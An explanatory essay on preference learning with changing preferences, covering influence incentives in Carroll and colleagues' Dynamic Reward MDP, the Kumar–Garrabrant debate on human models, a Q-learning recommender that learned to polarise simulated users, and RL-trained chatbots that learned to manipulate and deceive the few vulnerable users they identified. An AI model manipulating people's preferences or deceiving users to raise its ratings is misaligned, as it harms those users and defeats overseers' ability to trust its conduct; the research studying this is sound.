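# Changing and influenceable preferences, and whether an AI can model human values without modelling how to influence people

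## What would separate a model of people's values from a model of how to influence them?

Preference learning uses machine learning to estimate what people want from what they choose, say or approve of, so that a computer system can act on the estimate. Engineers use it because most human goals are too hard to write out in full as instructions. The usual methods treat a person's preferences as settled before the system starts interacting with them, but preferences change, partly because of AI systems. A system that tracks what people want may therefore also become able to change what they want. Some AI safety researchers would like systems to track preferences without gaining the ability to change them.

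A value model scores outcomes by a person's preferences, while an influence model predicts how the person's preferences or beliefs would change in response to each action the system might take.

### An assistant and a diet

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard all that and order her fast food.

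To build such an assistant by preference learning, its designers first collect evidence about what Alice likes, such as her ratings of past meals or her choices between pairs of suggestions. The system uses this evidence to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores each thing that might happen, with higher scores for what Alice prefers. R(s, a, s′) is the score when the assistant takes action a in situation s and situation s′ follows. Training then adjusts the assistant's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to maximise the total score over some period. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, follows the same steps. People judge a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

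This scheme has one reward function for the whole of Alice's story, although her two requests imply different scores for the same burger. Carroll and colleagues instead write the reward function as R_θ, where θ is the person's preference state, meaning whatever in them determines how they evaluate outcomes at a given time. This includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes. Alice has one θ when she is just back from the doctor and another at the end of a bad week, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which one to use to score the burger.

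The assistant's own behaviour can also alter θ. In a second version of the story, training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and it gets more reward for soothing her worries about her health than for encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which might horrify the Alice who made the first request.

### The case for leaving people out of the model

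If knowledge of how to sway people is dangerous, the bluntest remedy is to build systems that model people as little as possible. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, called for more research on this remedy. Kumar was then at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Their term "human models" means learned models of human preferences, approval or thinking in general, so it covers both value models and influence models.

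Part of Kumar and Garrabrant's case is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Suppose an advanced AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. The inspectors want a network they would consider good on reflection, but in the time they have, they can judge only whether it looks good. If the system contains no model of people, it could not have aimed to make the design look good to them, so a design that looks good probably is good. If the system does model human approval, some of the design's appeal may come from its fit to that model, which makes the inspection weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject. The higher the student's mark, the less it reveals about what the student knows. They admit that some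 of the problem remains without any human model, because engineers who reject flawed designs and rework the system are also selecting for designs that pass inspection. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts once per round of debugging and not throughout the system's own search.

The other part concerns mistakes in construction. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. Design space is the set of systems that engineers might build, arranged by similarity, and a bug is a small step in it. A good psychological model of a user predicts what mistakes the user will make, what loopholes the user will overlook, and how the user will respond to different behaviour by the system. The last prediction is an influence model. On this view, a small bug could turn a system that uses this model only to help into one that uses it to manipulate.

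Kumar and Garrabrant do not present the argument as decisive, and they list many difficulties with it. Human preferences are the main source of information about which behaviour is useful, so a system without that information is hard to use. A transit network is for human passengers, so it is doubtful that anyone could specify the task without modelling people at all. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them.

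One reader of the post thought the closeness claim sounded like magical thinking and gave a counterexample from police work. A data scientist trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that outputs a probability, on a crime database. The formula predicts whether detectives will ever solve a given case, so that they can focus on the solvable ones. The reader asked whether anyone should stop this project because the formula is too close in design space to a system that attempts the perfect crime.

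The crime-database regression shows that a system can predict one fact about people without coming close to exploiting them. It is a weaker reply to the worry about influence, because it predicts the outcomes of past cases and does not estimate what would happen if an offender behaved differently, although a burglar might learn a little from studying it. Garrabrant later made a narrower claim than the slogan about design space, which was that predicting a person across a wide range of inputs is a very similar task to manipulating that person. The regression covers nowhere near that range, but an assistant that has talked with millions of people might come close.

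*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), the transcript of a conversation, records a different objection from Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Shah agreed that a system that has learned a lot about people is closer to manipulating them. But human oversight also teaches a system about people. When they judge how it reasons, and not only whether its results are good, it learns about them in the course of satisfying them. A designer who wants a system that doesn't model people therefore has to give up that oversight, which Shah thought might well do more for safety than keeping the system ignorant of people.

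Shah also preferred to place systems on a scale by how much they model people, which depends mostly on their task. Physics is near one end, and sales and marketing are near the other. Feedback on reasoning would multiply the human information in a physics system several times over but would make little difference to a marketing system. Shah was happy to see developers favour the physics end, but doubted that a plan with very little human modelling would succeed.

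By the time of that conversation, Garrabrant had changed the argument to one about how hard it would be for an overseer to tell the two kinds of system apart. Garrabrant could imagine people learning to look inside a powerful system and tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, but telling legitimate thoughts about humans from manipulative ones seemed hopeless. This challenge is harder to answer than the original because it would hold even if a bug never turned one kind of system into the other. It also applies to Alice's assistant, which can't plan her meals by thinking only about physics. It needs some model of what she wants, and the only question is how restricted that model can be.

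### Frozen, drift and influence models

A value model supplies the scores R_θ for a given θ. Designers choose the source of θ separately, from three options that differ in what they let the system predict.

- A **frozen model** contains a value model that the system learned at one time and then held fixed. The system never observes θ directly, so it has a probability distribution over preference states, P(θ), and that distribution stays as it was.
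- A **drift model** contains P(θ′ | θ), the probability that a person now in preference state θ will next be in state θ′. The system's actions are not an input.
- An **influence model** contains P(θ′ | θ, a), the same probability given also that the system takes action a.

Salt is a convenient test case because researchers have measured how people's taste for it changes. *Behavioural Nudges, Physico-Chemical Solutions, and Sensory Strategies to Reduce People's Salt Consumption* describes a study in which Gary Beauchamp and colleagues put people on a controlled low-sodium diet. Within one to two months, the amount of salt the participants liked best in soup or crackers fell by 40 or 50 percent. The review *The Influence of Taste Liking* reports that people also come to prefer more salt when their sodium intake goes up. It adds that the diets in the long trials cut sodium by more than a fifth,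 and that nobody knows whether small cuts have the same effect.

Suppose Alice's assistant orders her dinners, and θ is how salty she likes her soup. Two months into a low-salt diet, a frozen model that learned her taste before the diet would recommend between 1.7 and 2 times the salt she now likes best.

The other two models need some numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a customer who likes salty soup has an 80 percent chance of coming to prefer mild soup after two months of low-salt dinners, and a 10 percent chance after two months of ordinary ones. Suppose also that half the customers in the assistant's records ate each menu. A drift model that learns from those records will calculate the average, 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 percent, and apply it to everybody.

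| Chance that Alice prefers mild soup in two months | Frozen model | Drift model | Influence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half chance of each menu, as in the records | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| Low-salt dinners | 0% | 45% | 80% |
| Ordinary dinners | 0% | 45% | 10% |

The drift model is accurate for the average customer as long as the mix of menus stays the same, but it can't predict the effect of changing the menu. The influence model can. A cautious designer could use it to see that low-salt dinners will probably change what Alice likes, and ask her first. A soup company could use the same prediction to keep her buying salty soup. The model contains no aim of its own, and whether a system has any reason to act on the prediction depends on the objective its designers gave it.

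A designer also can't fill in an influence model from common sense. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity*, a 2026 review, reports no consistent evidence that exposure to sweet foods or drinks increases a person's general liking for sweetness, although the salt studies might lead one to expect it. The trials' methods differ too much to settle the question. In a one-year trial described in another 2026 review, *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management*, people trying to keep weight off came to like sugary foods more if they avoided artificial and other calorie-free sweeteners, but not if they consumed the sweeteners. An assistant that removed sweeteners from Alice's menu to reduce her liking for sweet food might therefore increase it. To get the values of P(θ′ | θ, a) right, somebody has to observe what people do under each a.

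The action a also covers more than the choice of dinner. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses the same kind of transition rule, with an additional input for how the system presents information, frames options and asks for opinions. The paper separates this input from a because designers and institutions set it, whereas the trained policy selects a. Alice's tastes could shift because someone redesigned the menu screen, even if the policy didn't change.

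### What psychologists know about changing preferences

How much this matters depends on how much people's actual preferences change. Kanwal and Tran review several decades of research and conclude that preferences are layered and change over time, and that interaction partly forms them.

People's preferences have layers, including momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments and general values, and these often conflict. This complicates the story of Alice. When she asks for a burger, she may have stopped caring about her health, or she may care as much as ever and just be hungry. A single θ has to represent both cases, even though they call for different treatment.

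Some preferences would change without any AI system. Hunger and arousal alter what people find desirable. Priorities shift with age, from novelty and the approval of peers in adolescence towards close relationships later on. When two rewards are both far off, people tend to plan to wait for the later one, then take the earlier one when it becomes available, much as Alice did. A drift model could in principle forecast all of these changes from the time and date.

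Other changes are responses to what somebody else does. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which altering the flow of posts changed the emotions users expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less and became less politically polarised. The second result is more informative, because expressed emotions are quite different from preferences.

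Researchers have long disagreed about whether choosing changes preferences. In an experiment Jack Brehm devised in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected one's goes down. Following a 2010 critique by Chen and Risen, Izuma and Murayama (2013) explain in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that this pattern can appear even when no preference has changed. Ratings are noisy, so someone who rates two items equally and then picks one probably liked it slightly better all along, and the second ratings are likely to reflect that. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that asked participants to compare the items directly and found no effect of choosing. However, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences,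 not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments designed to avoid this flaw and concluded that the effect is real. The pooled result deserves more weight than one negative experiment, though the older studies probably exaggerated the size of the effect. According to Kanwal and Tran, the effect occurs mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain.

The same dispute arises in machine learning. If Alice's ratings change after she picks the lentil soup, the assistant may have changed her taste by offering the choice, or it may have obtained a better measurement of a taste that stayed the same. A model with fixed tastes and noisy ratings can fit this data, and so can a model in which the assistant influences her tastes.

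Asking people what they want raises the same difficulty. They favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by the number who survive than by the number who die, although the odds are the same. Their answers also depend on whether the questioner asks them to choose, rate or name a price. People sometimes infer their own preferences from what they seem to have chosen. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants picked a favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched the jars, and the participants then justified a choice they had not made. So asking Alice a question to learn θ may also change θ, and even the designer of a frozen model has to ask her something at the start.

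Anyone who wants to model people's values without modelling how to influence them must therefore answer two questions. Does a model that tracks changing preferences also have to predict how people respond to influence? And is a model that treats preferences as fixed any safer, or is it only wrong about people?

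## How do changing preferences give an AI system a reason to influence people?

Depending on its objective, Alice's assistant may have a reason to change her taste in soup. Suppose its training rewards it for how much Alice enjoys each dinner as she eats it, and the kitchen makes excellent mild soup but mediocre salty soup. A few dinners she dislikes could then lead to hundreds she likes, so the policy with the highest total score is one that changes her taste.

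### Adding preference states to a decision problem

To work out when this happens, Carroll and colleagues extended the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a system that makes one decision after another. An MDP has a set of situations, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next situation, and a single reward function. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

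Their version, the Dynamic Reward MDP, has five parts:

- S, the set of situations s outside the person's head, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- Θ, the set of preference states θ that the person could come to be in.
- A, the set of actions a open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the next situation is s′ and the next preference state is θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ in Θ.

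T covers changes in both the world and the person, so it includes the probabilities that an influence model would predict. But T describes how things actually happen, and the definition doesn't require the system to have access to T or contain any estimate of it.

Each R_θ scores every action the system could take, including actions taken when the person is in a different preference state. Alice has a view on her way home from the doctor about the burger she will want on Friday, and on Friday she has a view about the doctor's advice. Each preference state therefore has its own best policy, the one that would earn the most reward if R_θ scored every step. If a single policy is best under every preference state the person could reach, the designers can use it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to choose an objective U(ξ), which gives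 one score to a whole history ξ of situations, preference states and actions.

An engineer might hope to avoid that choice by treating θ as one more feature of the situation, like the contents of the fridge. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP with one reward function, which takes θ as an input. However, the reward function still has to score each step by somebody's preferences, and the obvious way to do it is to use the preferences the person has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective:

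U_RT(ξ) = the sum, over steps t = 0 to H − 1, of R_θ(t)(s, a, s′), where θ(t) is the preference state at step t.

The engineer has therefore chosen to score each step by the person's preferences at that moment, which is common in practice. A recommender system that learns by reinforcement usually gets its reward from clicks or similar signals, and each click reflects what the user prefers at the time. Alternatives include scoring every step by the preferences the person had at the start, but the real-time objective gives the system the clearest reason to change people.

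### Influence compared with doing nothing

People's preferences change anyway, so a definition of influence needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues compare with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step. The path that a person's preferences would take under π_noop is their natural preference change. It is a probability distribution over paths, because nobody can say exactly how a person will develop. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

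P(θ(0), …, θ(H − 1) | π) ≠ P(θ(0), …, θ(H − 1) | π_noop).

An influence incentive exists when this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under the chosen objective. If even one optimal policy leaves the path unchanged, there is no influence incentive by this definition, although the system might still settle on a policy that changes the path.

The definition covers influence regardless of why it happens. If an objective rewards a system only for behaving randomly, the best policy is to act at random. If doing so happens to unsettle people's tastes, the system has an influence incentive under the definition, even though it gains nothing from the change. Other researchers would call this a side effect. Carroll and colleagues count it as an incentive because they doubt that side effects are reliably milder than influence the system benefits from.

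The baseline is harder to find in real products, because a news feed has to show something and even an empty page would affect its readers. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as a recommender's inaction, because a site ranking posts by upvotes would show it by default. They concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change the conclusion about who had influenced whom.

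### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example concerns a man called Bob, who has two possible preference states. In his natural state he dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is back in his natural state at the next step. These are his scores:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
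|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's influenced preferences | −100 | +100 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree about which system is better. Over three steps, natural Bob would give a total of +30 to a system that always did nothing and −300 to one that always showed him conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob would give the first system −300 and the second +300. Each would judge all three steps by his own preferences, including any steps at which he had the other Bob's preferences.

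Under the real-time objective, if Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is three steps, the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At the first step the system shows him a conspiracy theory, which he scores −100. He is then a conspiracy theorist, so he scores the ones he sees at the second and third steps +100 each. The total is +100, while doing nothing for three steps would earn 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

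| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influence scores 100H − 200 and inaction scores 10H, so influence scores higher once H exceeds 200/90, or about 2.2. Mixed policies don't change the result. A system that waits before it starts scores 10 instead of 100 at each step of the delay, and a system that stops early scores −100 because an influenced Bob misses his conspiracy theories.

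The incentive arises because the objective uses natural Bob's score at only one step. Natural Bob would have scored all three steps at −100, but Bob's preferences have changed by the second step.

Adding up the scores of natural Bob and influenced Bob makes sense only if a point from one is worth the same as a point from the other, and nothing in the way systems learn reward functions guarantees that. A defender of the real-time objective could answer that if natural Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step much lower than −100, and lower still when the horizon is long, so that no later pleasure could outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues point out that influenced Bob could then exaggerate his scores too, and the two sets of numbers would grow without limit.

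A smaller example in the paper's appendix shows more clearly the problem with comparing scores across preference states. A person has two possible preference states and prefers in both that the system do nothing. In the original state, they score inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the altered state, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Influence puts them in the altered state at the next step, and inaction returns them to the original one. Over three steps, a system that always does nothing earns 15, while a system that influences twice and then does nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time objective therefore favours influence, even though the person opposes it in both states. Each altered score is the original score plus 20, so the incentive could come entirely from the person giving higher scores to everything after being influenced.

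This is a stronger case against the real-time objective than Bob's, because it doesn't depend on any view about which of two selves to believe. The paper's appendix uses Bob's scores in another example, where the influence seems more benign. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has started. The arithmetic and the incentive to influence are the same as in Bob's case, so finding an incentive doesn't settle whether the influence would be bad.

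### Why influence pays over a long horizon

Bob's case follows from his particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers a whole class of problems, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many situations and actions, and exactly two preference states, an original one and an altered one.
- The person starts with the original preferences, and acquires the altered ones only if the system takes a particular influence action in a situation that it is able to reach.
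- Every action has a certain outcome, with no chance involved.
- Once the person has the altered preferences, nothing brings the original ones back.

The theorem compares average rewards per step over an endless future. Let v be the average that some policy can earn after the change, scored under the altered preferences. Let u be the best average that any policy can earn without ever causing the change, scored under the original preferences. If v exceeds u by any amount, the real-time objective produces an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon.

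The proof rests on the fact that the cost of changing somebody is paid once and the benefit comes at every step afterwards. Suppose the system needs k steps to bring about the change, and earns C less during those steps than it would have earned by leaving the person alone. At horizon H its overall gain is then roughly

(v − u)(H − k) − C.

C is fixed and the other term grows with H, so the gain becomes positive once H exceeds k + C/(v − u). Averaged over an endless future, the reward lost in the first k steps shrinks to zero, so it doesn't affect the theorem's result. For Bob, v is 100, u is 10 and k is 1. C is 110 because the system gets −100 instead of +10, so H must exceed 1 + 110/90, again about 2.2 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. The reasoning still applies because the system can prevent this by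 showing him more conspiracy theories, which also earns the +100.

The important condition is that v exceeds u. If Bob were miserable as a conspiracy theorist and scored everything the system did at −100, converting him would not be worthwhile over any horizon. Under the real-time objective, systems therefore have a reason to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy or that come with higher scores, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to change people at random.

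Many systems have no fixed horizon and instead use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks each reward more the later it comes. If we repeat the comparison with Bob's scores over an endless future, influence is the best policy whenever γ is above 0.55. Designers who want a system to plan ahead commonly choose a γ close to 1.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

Making the system short-sighted helps with some kinds of influence but doesn't remove the problem. A system that needs ten steps to change somebody's politics can't learn to do it in training episodes that last five. Even a system that could do it in five may not have enough time left to make up for the reward it gave up along the way.

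Clickbait works the other way round, because a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. Suppose a trusting reader is worth 8 points when the site serves clickbait and 5 when it serves news. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned. A disillusioned reader is worth 1 point for news and 0 for clickbait, but trusts the site again after being served news once. A system with a horizon of one step serves clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. A system with a horizon of two steps starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 13 points, whereas clickbait followed by news earns 9.

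What the system does next depends on whether its two-step horizon is the length of the whole interaction or only how far ahead it plans. In the first case, it finishes with clickbait, because no later step remains in which to lose the reader's trust. In the second, it makes a new two-step plan at each step, and news is always the better first move, so it never shows the clickbait. The best policies that Carroll and colleagues report for their clickbait example follow this pattern. They say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test of the idea succeeded. They also describe a hypothetical case in which a longer horizon lets a recommender discover how to make people addicted, which takes more than one step. They say it is still an open question whether recommenders in use have learned harmful long-term strategies.

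No single cut-off separates safe horizons from unsafe ones either. In another of the paper's examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence takes one step to work, loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as its appeal wears off. The system can't stop once it has started. With a horizon of one step, it can't influence the person. From two to five steps, it can, but inaction scores higher. Influence is the best policy from six to fifteen steps, and inaction scores higher again from sixteen steps onwards. A designer who knew these numbers could choose a horizon of four or twenty steps, but another kind of influence would have different thresholds.

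A system can also have a longer horizon than its designers think. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. Such a system looks only one step ahead, because it picks the video with the highest prediction without planning later recommendations. But its engineers repeatedly retrain it on what happened after its own recommendations, so each new set of predictions reflects its latest behaviour, which it then improves on. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process ends at the same policy that deliberate planning over the whole session would have found. They therefore think the recommender's real horizon is the longest period its predictions cover. Nobody knows how close real systems come to that policy, because users also change for other reasons and engineers adjust the rankings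 by hand. David Krueger and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that a training set-up could give a system meant to be short-sighted a reason to influence people.

### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

The best policies so far were worked out from the full table of payoffs, but a system in training can learn only from the results of its own actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find such a policy on its own.

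Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. A recommender's records leave out much of what matters about a user. For example, two students may have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics. This hidden difference is in effect a preference state, and recommendations can change it. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw this as a causal chain in which a recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. Such a chain creates an instrumental control incentive, which means that the system can score better by affecting a variable, here the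 user's opinions, because that variable affects its objective.

In their simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It gets one point for every click, with a discount factor of 0.999. Each simulated user has three hidden numbers, the probabilities of clicking on an item from each source:

| Simulated user | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
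|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans then let the users' preferences change. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing item, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages above 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. Left-wing items have the same effect on right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing items, and centrists' preferences don't change. The rule simplifies a finding from social media research that heavy exposure to the opposing side can make people more partisan.

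The recommender learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every combination of situation and action. The number estimates how much reward is still to come if the system takes action a now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each recommendation the algorithm corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for the new situation, and α sets the size of the correction. For each source, the situation s included the number of items the system had shown so far and the number of those the user had clicked on, which made six counts in total.

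The policy it learned for left-wing users had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing items, and the user's clicks revealed what kind of user they were. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing items, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing items, and by then the users were more left-wing than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the finished policy for 10,000 sessions with each user, and found the same three phases with four users who had not been part of the training.

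A rough calculation for the strong-left user shows how the middle phase can increase total clicks. A right-wing item gets 0.1 clicks on average where a left-wing one would have got 0.4, so showing seven of them loses 2.1 clicks. If those seven items raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items from 0.4 to the ceiling of 0.75, the last fifteen recommendations get 11.25 clicks instead of 6, a gain of 5.25. The probability would reach the ceiling if each right-wing item multiplied it by about 1.09 on average.

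It is less clear how much the recommender gained over more innocent policies. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has done best, and this rule earned a similar total reward. They find this more concerning, because the algorithm kept arriving at the manipulative policy over several rounds of retraining when a harmless one would have done about as well. But the simple rule also polarises left-wing and right-wing users a little by accident, since about three of its ten random recommendations come from the opposing side, and some of its reward may come from that. A recommender that could never show partisans the other side would have been a better comparison.

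The simulation tests whether an ordinary algorithm will find and use a polarising effect if one exists, and this algorithm clearly did. It had no instructions to polarise anyone, but it learned to treat users on the left, on the right and in the centre differently. The simulation can't show how strongly recommendations change real people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves. The five simulated users also never changed their minds for any reason outside the feed.

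### Influence without an influence model

The recommender did this without an influence model. Its table contains only estimates of future clicks. It has no entry for θ, so the recommender can't predict what anyone's preferences will be after a given recommendation. During training, showing right-wing items to left-wing users tended to lead to situations with many later clicks. The correction rule credited those clicks to the earlier recommendation, so the right-wing item ended up with a high value in the table. The system has no separate component for modelling opinion change that an engineer could remove.

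Removing the click records would not be a practical remedy either. Any record of how past recommendations fared carries some information about the user's hidden preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the system couldn't learn which recommendations succeed without such records. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that a system that maximises reward has to learn implicitly how people's preferences respond, because those responses are part of its environment.

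This weakens the hope that designers can make a system safe by giving it a value model and leaving out the influence model. To learn to polarise users, the recommender needed only an objective that counted later clicks and training on users whose later clicks depended on what it had shown them. If recommendations had not affected the simulated users' preferences, the same algorithm would have had no polarising effect to discover. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this comparison in their definition, under which a recommender exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

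Language models can also learn to influence people by trial and error. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up ratings that real products collect. The chatbots reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation and deception. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, about two with vulnerable users. The experiment is less clear evidence than the recommender that a system can learn to influence people without prior knowledge of how to do it, because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about flattery and persuasion, while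 the recommender had only six counts and a record of clicks.

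## Can a model follow changing preferences without predicting how people respond to influence?

In principle, a drift model can forecast how people's preferences will change without predicting how they would respond to any particular action by the system. This separation lasts only while the system keeps behaving as it did when its designers collected the data, and only if the model never has access to useful records of which action each person received.

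### What a drift model learns

Take a system that follows some policy π, so that a person in preference state θ receives action a with probability π(a | θ). A drift model fitted to the results estimates how often people in state θ move to state θ′, whatever the system did in between. Since the system must have done one thing or another, that frequency is a sum over its actions:

P(θ′ | θ) = Σ_a π(a | θ) P(θ′ | θ, a).

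Each P(θ′ | θ, a) on the right is the response to one action, and π(a | θ) weights it by how often the system takes that action. The 45 percent in the soup example was a sum of this kind, with equal weights on 80 and 10. A drift model gives only this total, so if the system has ten actions, there is one equation for ten unknown responses.

In two invented worlds, a person's preferences shift with the same overall probability, 0.2 per step. In World A, the probability is 0.2 whatever the system does. In World B, it is 0.4 after action 1 and zero after action 0. The system takes each action half the time, choosing independently at each step.

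| Chance that a person's preferences shift | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| After action 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After action 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Drift model, fitted while the system takes each action half the time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| True rate once the system always takes action 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two drift models are identical, and more data on preferences alone would not distinguish the worlds. If the system then switches permanently to action 1, the drift model remains accurate in World A but forecasts half the true rate in World B. If nobody shifts back, 49 percent of people have shifted after three steps in World A and 78 percent in World B.

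The total does limit the terms somewhat. With equal weights and a total of 0.2, the response to action 1 must be between 0 and 0.4, so World B is the extreme case. If the system had taken action 1 nine times out of ten, the response would have to be between 0.11 and 0.22. If it had taken action 1 only one time in twenty, any response from 0 to 1 would fit. A drift model is therefore close to an influence model for the actions the system usually takes, but may contain no information about how people respond to the actions it rarely takes.

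*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) derives the same kind of sum for predictions that affect what they predict, and calculates the extra error from ignoring that effect. In one example, a lender charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose each applicant's score changes the outcome by α times the score. If the lender trains a forecasting model on applicants scored by an old formula, then uses it on applicants scored by a new one, the model's squared error rises by α² times the average squared gap between the two formulas' scores. With α = 0.5 and scores 0.2 apart, each forecast is off by a further 0.1. The extra error is zero only if the scores have no effect or both formulas give each applicant the same score.

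### When logged actions identify the responses

The separation fails if the data also record which action each person received and the system chose those actions at random. In 1,000 records from World A, about 100 of the 500 people who received each action will have shifted. In World B, about 200 will have shifted after action 1 and none after action 0. Anyone with these records can build an influence model by counting the shifts after each action.

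Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for how many trials it takes to detect such a difference. If the chances of a shift after the two actions are p₀ and p₁, the number of people needed per action is about

N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²],

where 3.841 is the threshold for statistical significance at the 5 percent level. World B needs about eight people per action, although with so few the expected result only just reaches the threshold, and a careful experimenter would want more. Responses of 0.15 and 0.25 need about 123 people per action, and responses of 0.19 and 0.21 need about 3,070. A drift model would contain the same 0.2 in every one of these cases.

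Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for cases where the two responses are too close to tell apart with the number of trials a designer can run. A company with a hundred million users could easily detect a slight influence that a small company might not. Their formula also assumes that an action affects everyone in the same way. An action that pushed left-wing users to the left and right-wing users to the right could leave the average opinion unchanged, so a test on averages would miss it.

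The actions have to be chosen at random because ordinary records mix the effect of an action with the reasons for choosing it. Doctors who expect a patient to die may offer palliative care instead of treatment aimed at a cure, and patients in palliative care die more often. Death rates alone can't show whether the choice of care led to deaths or the doctors correctly predicted who would die.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a system always gives the same output for the same features of a person, and nothing else restricts the possible effects, then no amount of data can identify the effect of the output. Suppose the true outcome is 2x + 3ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ is the system's prediction, and the system's rule is ŷ = x. Everyone's outcome is then 5x, the same as if the outcome depended only on x and the prediction had no effect. A designer who wanted to prevent a system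 from learning how people respond to its outputs might therefore give it a fixed rule with no randomness.

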